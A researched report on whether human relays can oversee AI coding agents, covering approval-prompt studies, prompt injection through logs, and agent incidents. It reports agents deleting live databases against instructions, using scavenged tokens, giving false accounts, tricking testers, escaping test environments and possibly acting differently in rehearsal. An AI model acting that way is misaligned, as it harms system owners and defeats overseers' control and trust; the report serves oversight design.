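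Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' changes because they were getting careless or because the agents were getting better. Yu and colleagues think carelessness is more likely, but say they can't rule out better agents. They point out that the changes didn't get smaller, and that approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell during the first half of the year. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments. In a statistical model, a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, whereas improvement in the agents should have shown up as an effect of the date.

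I would expect the same drop in comments if the code had improved, though, since there is less to say about good code.

The comparison between experience and date is also unreliable, because each reviewer gained experience as the months went by, and half of them had done 17 reviews or fewer. The median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that probably reflects a growing queue more than slower reading. Reviewers approved more and commented less, but nobody measured the quality of the code, so we don't know whether they also missed more faults.

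AI agents have improved considerably since 2025. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, so the escort gets less practice at finding them and has more reason to stop looking.

False alarms make this worse. Suppose one command in 10,000 is harmful, and the escort has a 60 per cent chance of recognising it but also wrongly suspects 1 per cent of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they are fairly generous to the escort. Over 10,000 commands he would raise about 100 false alarms and have a 60 per cent chance of catching the harmful command, so fewer than one alarm in 150 would be real. Each false alarm delays a repair and annoys an engineer who has done nothing wrong. An escort who learns from this will raise fewer alarms, which makes him more likely to let the harmful command through.

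### Honest mistakes and hidden ones

The nurses and the Citibank staff were dealing with honest mistakes. The code-review researchers planted their flaws on purpose, but they based them on standard examples and didn't try to persuade anyone to approve them. An escort may face someone who is trying to win approval for flawed work, so these numbers may not apply to escorts.

The detection rates from these experiments probably overstate how often escorts would catch sabotage, even before allowing for the skill gap. A hostile programmer, unlike an honest one, chooses which mistakes to make, and would choose the kind that 21 per cent of reviewers notice over the kind that 65 per cent notice. She can also make a command more complicated than necessary, or send it when the escort is in a hurry.

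Reviewers can also miss faults because they trust the person who did the work. Code reviewers commonly consider an author's track record, which is reasonable when authors are honest, since someone whose last hundred changes were fine will probably get the next one right. But a spy can make a hundred good repairs before making a harmful change. Asking questions also works less well when the person is dishonest. A nurse asked by a colleague how she arrived at a dose may notice her own mistake while explaining it, but a hostile engineer will have prepared an answer, and an escort who can't follow the command can't easily tell whether that answer is true.

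Some differences favour the escort. He often sees one command at a time and can refuse to continue until he understands it, while the programmers in Braz's first experiment had about 140 lines to read. An attack also sometimes requires a step unrelated to the job, such as copying a password file during a firewall update, whereas an honest mistake can look entirely ordinary. An escort with modest skills could catch such a step if he knew what the job was supposed to involve. He would be much less likely to catch a harmful change to the firewall itself, because the engineer was there to change the firewall.

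## What happens when people approve or carry out an AI agent's commands?

Millions of people already do something like an escort's job, because AI coding agents often ask their users for permission before running a command. These users aren't strictly relays, but they are the best available evidence of how people behave when a machine sends them one command after another. They approve nearly all the commands, and in the largest test they also approved most of the dangerous ones.

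### How agents reach live systems

Most of the evidence concerns Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It can run on a developer's computer and use the developer's access, including to any production system that the developer's passwords or cloud permissions allow it to reach. Developers limit this access in several ways, and many combine them.

People can approve an AI agent's commands through prompts. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. An escort sees roughly the same thing when an engineer sends him a command without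 explaining it.

Users can also approve commands in advance by writing rules for which ones the agent may run without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are much broader than they look. A rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or contact a cloud service. Anthropic reports that 43 per cent of users had rules of this kind and another 5 per cent had rules that allow every command, but does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules.

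Even a narrow list has a weakness, because it filters commands by their text and not their effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. In 52 of the reports, a filter on command text contributed to the problem because it didn't account for what the command would do.

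A third option is to have a second AI model approve the agent's actions, which Anthropic calls auto mode. Obviously harmless actions go ahead, and the second model allows or blocks the rest. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. But an escort usually hears the engineer's explanation before deciding.

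Finally, users can turn off the checks altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic also found that 62 per cent of users had either used this mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

All four arrangements are common in late 2026, but approving each action is becoming less common. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Large organisations on its Enterprise plans still had to turn it on. OpenAI's agent, Codex, has a similar option called Auto-review.

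These figures cover software development in general, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions involved a live system. Developers may well be more careful when working on one. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Nearly every prompt gets a yes

Anthropic's earlier article on how it built auto mode reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company was reporting 97 per cent. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too, so these rates don't prove that people are careless.

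The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work, but 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Anthropic sees this difference as a warning sign. A plan in plain language is easier to judge than a line of code, and users see it while they still have a real choice about what happens next. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different design, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would catch 39 per cent of dangerous plans.

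The better test is to see what people do with a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and once in each session the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about how they responded to the prompts.

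People refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It allowed only six of the commands that people refused, so requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 943, barely more than auto mode alone.

The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Research on vigilance would predict this decline. Fifty prompts is not many, since Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions in a day.

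There are reasons for caution about these results. Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing the prompts with its own product. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and people working on their employer's live database might read the prompts more closely. Auto mode had also done somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing 17 per cent of 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone too far. Anthropic wrote then that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action, though the later experiment suggests that few people do, at least on somebody else's project.

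Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions where people approved the actions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, and those who kept the manual prompts may have been doing riskier work.

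### When people do better

Two independent experiments found much higher refusal rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 requests from an AI agent. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

The other experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, it might read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

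| Who decided | What they saw | Bad actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | A command, in the middle of a coding task | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers | A short description of the action | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers | The exact details of the action | 56.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers | The details, the user's instructions and a full history | 67.5% |
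| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers | The same information, arranged to show the overall consequence | 75.8% |
| Yan's participants who approved each action | A plain description of the action | 59.6% |

The volunteers in the two independent experiments only had to judge requests, and bad requests were common. Anthropic's testers were also trying to get coding done, and each met only one dangerous command. An escort has no other work to distract him, like the volunteers, but he may wait a very long time for a bad command, like the testers. His results might fall somewhere between theirs, before allowing for the skill gap.

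Better information seems to help a lot. Volunteers who saw the user's instructions and a full history refused about two-thirds of the bad requests, while those who saw only a short description refused under half. Rearranging the same information may have helped further, but with 20 people in each group, the improvement could be chance. Volunteers with more information also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86 per cent with the most elaborate screen compared with 92 per cent with the simplest. Even with the most elaborate screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the bad requests.

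Yan also tested whether people would do better if they set their own rules beforehand. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. This group did worse, blocking about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who were asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the agent asked about an action that went too far, they said yes two-thirds of the time. Of the 148 such actions that went through, people had explicitly approved 133.

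Some of those approvals were reasonable. The agent asked 31 people for permission to phone the airport and confirm a flight, and all of them agreed. The call might have been useful. It is harder to explain why 17 of 23 people let the agent read private messages unrelated to the task. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt protected by them, but Yan's experiment didn't test this.

### What users say about the prompts

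For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent that they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true share is probably higher.

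One interviewee reads every request and finds it exhausting. Another said that approving everything by hand defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), found that only 3 of its 16 participants read prompts carefully, and that 13 used the "Always Allow" button, which grants standing permission, just to make the prompts go away.

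However, three-quarters of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56 per cent said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. Someone who can't understand a command may still notice that it deletes something. But maintaining a live system largely involves writing files and using administrator rights, so an escort would see these warning signs constantly.

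Experienced users tend to approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions up to January 2026, and jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises AI research, gives the main figures. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people with at least 750 sessions. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something looks unusual.

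With practice, people seem to stop screening commands and concentrate on interrupting the agent when it goes wrong. Interrupting it does little against a fast mistake. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code deleted his files at that rate, more than 460 a second. Most of his work could have been gone by the time he noticed and reached for the keyboard.

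### The engineer who followed an agent's advice

The closest public match to a human relay for an AI agent happened at Meta in March 2026. The Information, a technology news outlet, first reported it, based on internal communications and an incident report, and Meta confirmed it.

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used one of the company's in-house AI agents to analyse it. The engineer intended the answer only for himself, but the agent posted it publicly on the forum without asking him. An employee then followed the advice, which was wrong. As a result, for almost two hours, employees could see company and user data that they were not authorised to view, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta rated the incident "SEV1", its second-highest level of severity.

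Meta said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company also said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made data public. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton stressed that the agent had only answered a question. A footer labeled the answer as a bot's, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that he knew this. Clayton said the engineer could have avoided the incident if he had "known better, or did other checks".

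The agent acted without approval, as The Information reported, but only by posting. A person made the change that exposed the data. This was nominally view-only advice, but the employee seems to have acted much like a relay, carrying out instructions without foreseeing their effect. Neither Meta nor the news reports have described the advice or the exact change, so outsiders can't tell how hard the mistake was to spot.

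Requiring a relay wouldn't have prevented this, because the employee was already acting as one. The agent couldn't change the settings itself, but that gave no protection once an employee with access did what it suggested. Labeling the advice as AI-generated didn't help either, because the employee knew its source and followed it anyway.

Meta says a more knowledgeable or more careful engineer would have caught the mistake. That is probably true but not very reassuring, because Meta employs many skilled engineers, and this one presumably knew more about its systems than a typical digital escort knew about Microsoft's. A company that wants to rely on escorts for AI agents would need someone better prepared than he was in every session.

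Limits on the employee's own access might have been more dependable. If one employee's change can expose sensitive data to unauthorised colleagues, the company could require a second person to confirm any change that widens access, or have software test who would gain access before the change takes effect. Neither safeguard depends on someone noticing bad advice. The software test also wouldn't have relied on a second person who might be tired too.

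Nobody had assigned this employee to check the agent's work. He was looking for an answer to a problem and found one. An escort, by contrast, knows that checking is part of his job, which should help if he has the knowledge to do it.

### A deleted database and a code freeze

In July 2025, technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. He had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

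The freeze was only an instruction, and the software did not enforce it. Yan describes a similar case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

A relay would very likely have saved Lemkin's database, even if the escort had no technical skill. The escort would only have had to refuse every command during the freeze, and an agent without credentials can't override a refusal. A skilled reviewer would also have helped, but only if the agent had been forced to wait for his approval. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced the most dependable fix afterwards. The company began automatically separating the database that the agent uses for development from the one that serves customers, so that a mistake during development can't reach live data, even if no one is watching.

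The agent told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work, but he found that it did, and he got his data back. The Stack, a technology news site, was unsympathetic to him for believing the agent, and quoted Masad as saying that Replit offers "a one-click restore". The agent's wrong answer matters for escorting because an escort who doesn't understand a system has to ask the less-trusted party what just happened. Zhong and colleagues found that in 68 per cent of the reports where they could establish the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11 per cent it gave a false account of events.

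### Amazon's thirteen-hour interruption

The dispute over Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is about whether to blame the agent or its permissions. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption to one of its systems in December 2025. According to The Standard's account of the report, engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". One of the Financial Times's anonymous sources, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, said engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

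Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The newspaper had also reported a second outage involving AI. Amazon's public statement calls the claim that the second outage affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that it did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

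Amazon is right that permissions were a cause, since Kiro could only delete what it had the right to delete. But permissions explain why the deletion was possible, not why it was chosen. An engineer fixing a small fault would probably have tried something less drastic than deleting the whole environment. The permissions and the decision can both be causes, and Amazon has an interest in blaming the permissions because it sells Kiro.

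The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the AI tools had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes. Amazon blamed the permissions for the interruption, but afterwards it also made review by a colleague mandatory for access to production.

That check would probably have worked here. A plan to delete and recreate an environment is easy to recognise as dangerous, and an AWS engineer knows enough to propose an alternative. A less skilled person relaying the commands might also have stopped it, if the command clearly showed that it would delete something and they felt able to question it. According to Amazon, a correctly configured role would have prevented the interruption without either person having to step in.

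### Later incidents

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that provides software to car rental businesses. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent, Cursor running on an Anthropic model, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to solve it by deleting a storage volume. To do that, it searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it. The founder, Jeremy Crane, was still restoring service thirty hours later.

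In a relay, the agent might still have found the token, but it couldn't have used it without the escort. He would have received a request to delete a storage volume during a routine task, which should have made him ask why. He might not have realised that the volume held the live database, since the job was supposed to involve only the staging copy. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion regardless of what he knew, and backups that the token couldn't reach would have made the deletion much less serious.

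Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an unsupervised agent whose access to a production server reportedly let it wipe months of editing work.

Public accident reports give some idea of how human review goes wrong, though they can't show how common accidents are, since people rarely write about an agent that worked. Zhong and colleagues counted the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't contain enough information for the user to decide. Limits or failures in the software around the agent contributed to 218 reports. These numbers overlap because a case can have several causes, but they suggest that many of the accidents would still have happened if the only change had been better reviewers.

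A mistake that an AI agent made in July 2026 would have been among the harder ones for a reviewer to catch. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report whose title quotes the agent's admission, describes how the agent destroyed a production database that it had mistaken for the test one. Backups recovered only part of the data. A command that wipes a test database can be ordinary, so a skilled programmer could fully understand it and still approve it. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to check which database the command would reach. An escort with no programming experience could do that if someone gave him a list of the live systems and told him to check it.

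## How far is an AI agent like a less-trusted technician?

An escort who relays an AI agent's commands has much the same job as one who relays an engineer's. In both cases, whoever writes the commands usually knows more than the escort and learns about the system without logging in, and the escort's employer wants to spend little on him. The system owner's reasons for distrusting the agent and the engineer are less similar. An AI agent is also harder to escort than a person in some respects and easier in others.

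### A wider skill gap

Microsoft's escorts struggled mainly because they knew less than the engineers they escorted. With an AI agent the gap could be wider, at least in security. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no weak point planted for models to find, and it followed many practices that security experts recommend.

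*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's test network without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its networks before. The institute had reported the first model to get through a small, weakly defended network only in April.

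The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards used in the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. So the test doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a real company. But safeguards limit what a model will do without making it less skilled, so they don't narrow the skill gap. The lack of a security team matters more for escorting, because an escort would at least be watching.

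Breaking into a network is also different from maintaining one, though both require understanding how its parts depend on each other. A model that finds a way in that the builders hadn't planned could probably also write a command whose effect an escort wouldn't notice.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. The best human specialists may therefore still be able to check the model's work, but they don't usually apply for jobs as escorts.

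### When the checker costs more than the work

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost about $11 an hour. Insight Global has advertised escort jobs at $18 to $34 an hour, so an escort who watched all of that run would have earned roughly $280 to $520, well above the cost of the AI.

These figures are rough, because they come from a hacking test and because waiting for a person to paste in each command would make the run longer. But they suggest that an AI agent's escort could easily be the most expensive part of the job, whereas Microsoft's escorts were probably cheaper than the engineers they supervised. That would give employers a reason to pay escorts less, have them watch several agents at once, or do without them.

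An owner could also spend the savings on a better escort. If an AI agent does the work of five engineers, the owner might keep one of them to check it. The technology doesn't prevent this, but Microsoft had a similar choice and took what its own programme manager called the path of least resistance.

### What the agent learns

To repair a system, an AI agent needs to see error messages, settings and logs, just as an engineer does, but it may learn more from them than an engineer would. The AI Security Institute used AI models to look for mistakes in the configuration of its own cloud systems, and they found some, though the approaches that involved more human effort gave clearer results. Still, an AI agent that reads a firewall's settings to update them might also notice a way through the firewall.

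Engineers and AI models differ in how they retain this knowledge. An engineer remembers it, so her employer can't delete it and a foreign intelligence service can ask her about it. An AI model doesn't normally remember earlier sessions unless someone has set it up to. But the text of the session usually passes through the computers of the company that runs the model, and the company may keep a copy. One such company could hold detailed records about thousands of customers' systems, which would be a far more attractive target than any single engineer.

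An owner can avoid this by running a model on its own computers, cut off from the internet, and deleting the session when the work is done. Nobody can do the equivalent with an engineer. But the owner can then use only models whose developers allow them to be run this way, and these may not be the most capable.

### Speed, copies and hostile text

An AI agent can write commands much faster than anyone can read them, but in a strict relay it has to wait for the escort. If he takes a minute over each command, he will get through 480 in an eight-hour day, and the agent could write that many in a morning. He will make every repair late, and his employer will notice the delays before it notices any harm he prevents.

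The engineers whom Microsoft's escorts supervised each had their own habits and gaps in knowledge, but if a company gives the same work to fifty copies of one AI model, all fifty may be wrong about the same thing. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy succeeded, though the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median. The copies shared an ability despite working at different speeds, and they could share a blind spot in the same way.

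Copies of a model can share the same false belief, which makes an escort's experience with them less useful than it seems. If forty copies have sent him the same command and nothing has gone wrong, he will reasonably trust it the next time, even if all forty shared a false belief that hadn't yet mattered. Asking another copy for a second opinion won't help much either, because it may make the same mistake. At Citibank, three people approved a payment because they all misunderstood the software in the same way. However, a company that finds a fault in a model can correct it for every copy at once, whereas fifty engineers would each need retraining.

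An attacker can also hijack an AI agent through the text it reads, an attack called prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can mistake part of the material for an instruction. Outsiders can influence a lot of the material involved in maintenance. A web server's log, for example, records some of what visitors send, so a visitor could send an order to copy the password file, addressed to any AI system that later reads the log. An AI agent might obey the order, whereas an engineer would ignore it and probably report it.

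In a relay, the escort would deliver this attack himself by pasting the log into the agent's window. Vetting the model beforehand wouldn't help, because nothing was wrong with it when the session began. But the escort would have some chance of noticing, since the hijacked agent's next command might be unrelated to the job.

### Persuading the escort

An AI agent in a relay has no credentials, so it can act only by getting a person to act for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI models and people. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics and prepared in advance,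 but the AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, an AI model raised donations by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

The study did not test whether people approve commands, and its results may not apply to escorts. An escort has rules to follow and could lose his job, while a participant who changes her mind about a policy risks nothing. The escort also has reason to be suspicious from the start, which survey participants discussing politics probably don't have.

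Some of the details are still worrying. The AI models' advantage over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when a persuader was wrong, since the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt the other side had lied or made things up. An escort who depends on the agent to explain its commands has the same two weaknesses. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again months later, but an escort needs to be persuaded only long enough to run a command.

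The AI models' advantage seems to have come mostly from volume. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. Microsoft's engineers described a job to the escort in a sentence or two, but an AI agent could send him three pages that answer every doubt he might have.

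More direct evidence comes from the AI Security Institute's tests of agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that the agents took actions nobody had authorised. These included an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code, which an escort would need to resist.

### What would deter a model?

A recording of the session deters most engineers, who could lose their jobs or go to prison for sabotage. It is unclear what would deter an AI model, which has no wages or career to lose. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but nobody has shown that this prospect restrains a model as the prospect of prison restrains a person. If it did have an effect, it might teach the model to avoid getting caught, as it does some people. Investigators can still use the recording to work out what happened, and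 the developer can try to fix the problem, but only after the damage has occurred.

The companies that make and run the models can be deterred, because they have money and reputations to lose. But deterrence only works if someone can show that the model was at fault and not, say, the customer's permissions. Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed about which was to blame for the Kiro interruption.

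### What is easier with an AI agent

An AI agent's work is much easier to record than a human technician's. The agent works through text, so an owner that runs the agent itself can save everything the agent reads and writes, in order. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which most engineers don't do. An escort could check whether a command matches the stated plan, although the plan may not be the real reason for the command.

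An owner can also have an AI agent rehearse a job more times than a human engineer would tolerate. The owner can have the agent do the job a hundred times on a copy of the system, then check the results before letting it work on the original.

Rehearsal works best for finding fairly common faults. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one run out of ten, twelve rehearsals still have a 28 per cent chance of all going well. To be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below one in 10,000, an owner would need about 30,000 rehearsals without a single failure, which is at least possible with software. The copy also has to resemble the live system closely, which is hard to achieve. Specialists worked on Zero Energy for months and still left a setup error in it. A model that can tell a rehearsal from real work might also behave differently in each.

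Finally, stopping an AI agent doesn't hurt anyone's career. An escort who ends an engineer's session on a vague suspicion has in effect accused a colleague, who is probably innocent and may complain. With an AI agent, the escort can end the session just because something feels odd, and the owner can cut the agent's permissions that night and restore them in the morning. But the server will still be broken, so an owner with nobody else to repair it may be as reluctant to stop as the Swedish Transport Agency was.

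### Different reasons for distrust

The Pentagon's main worry about engineers in China was that the Chinese government could force them to help it. The owner of a sensitive system has other reasons to distrust an AI agent.

| Reason for distrust | Engineer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from a government | The main worry about Microsoft's engineers in China | Would fall on the company that makes or runs the model |
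| Honest mistakes | Happen, usually one person at a time | Happen, and many copies may make the same one |
| Hijacking | An attacker has to deceive, bribe or threaten her | An attacker may only need to place text where the agent will read it |
| Unwanted goals | Money, a grudge or political beliefs | Training may leave the model with aims that its developer didn't intend |

The reason for distrust affects what the escort has to look for. A spy tries to make a harmful command look ordinary, but an agent that has made a mistake isn't hiding anything, so its command may be plainly destructive, such as deleting a storage volume during a routine job. If most of the danger from AI agents comes from mistakes, an escort with modest skills would be more useful with them than with a possible spy.

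Most publicly known accidents with coding agents look like mistakes, but some test results are harder to explain that way. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, describes tests in which the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects that other people's software would have used. No real systems were involved. Testers generally design such simulations to bring out bad behaviour, so 29.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often the model would do this during ordinary maintenance. The results do suggest that an escort can't assume every harmful command is a mistake.

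In OpenAI's own tests of the same model, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI sells the model, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The two findings are still compatible, because a model can behave better than its predecessor and still misbehave often enough to need watching.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported two incidents that affected real organisations in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies disclosed what had happened, but the European Commission's AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and asked for more.

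On 6 December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open this month and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. It is disputed whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption excludes this kind of testing, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

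Neither incident involved an escort or a maintenance job, and a strict relay would have given the agents no direct connection to the outside world. But OpenAI and Anthropic got some boundaries wrong even though they know their models better than any customer does and had good reason to contain them. An owner who relies on boundaries around an agent should expect to make similar mistakes.

### Models as insiders

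Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar argument in a post on 10 October. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told companies to assume that any advanced model they use could be compromised, and to treat it as an insider risk. He reasoned that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, without claiming that models are malicious. Companies already deal with powerful employees by checking their identity, limiting their privileges, logging what they do and restricting where they can go.

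Nadella wrote that "we need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it." A company would limit a model's access and actions from outside, without relying on the model to restrain itself. He also wanted "tamper-proof human readable evidence" of every meaningful action, independent audits so that no model checks its own work, and an emergency brake that lets an authorised person stop a model mid-task. He called transparent reasoning "non-negotiable" but not sufficient, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's account of itself reliably faithful.

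A human relay fits some of this very well, since the model supplies the intelligence and the escort has the authority and can stop at any time. It fits the part about identity badly because the agent has no account of its own. Its commands run with the escort's rights and under his name, whereas an insider has her own account, limits and log entries. Nadella's approach would more naturally give the agent a narrow account and let it work within it. Companies do much the same with staff, and few have someone read every command an employee types.

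Nadella also wrote that a provider's assurances do not relieve a company of responsibility for the models it uses. The same advice would have applied to the Pentagon, which accepted Microsoft's description of escorting without learning who the engineers were. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells cloud services in which companies run and control AI agents, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest and applies equally to Microsoft's own models.

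Microsoft has also tried to shape how those models themselves behave. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published as a draft in September, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document intended to guide development from 2027. Microsoft had not yet used it in training and was asking for comments. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

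The rule about failing suits maintenance work. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had run into a credentials problem, and it would have done no harm if it had stopped and reported it. But a written rule works only as well as the model has been trained to follow it. Jason Lemkin's agent deleted his database despite a clear instruction not to change anything. Nadella's outside controls are a better basis for trusting a model with a live system because they don't depend on the model following the rules.

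### Judging a model by its passport

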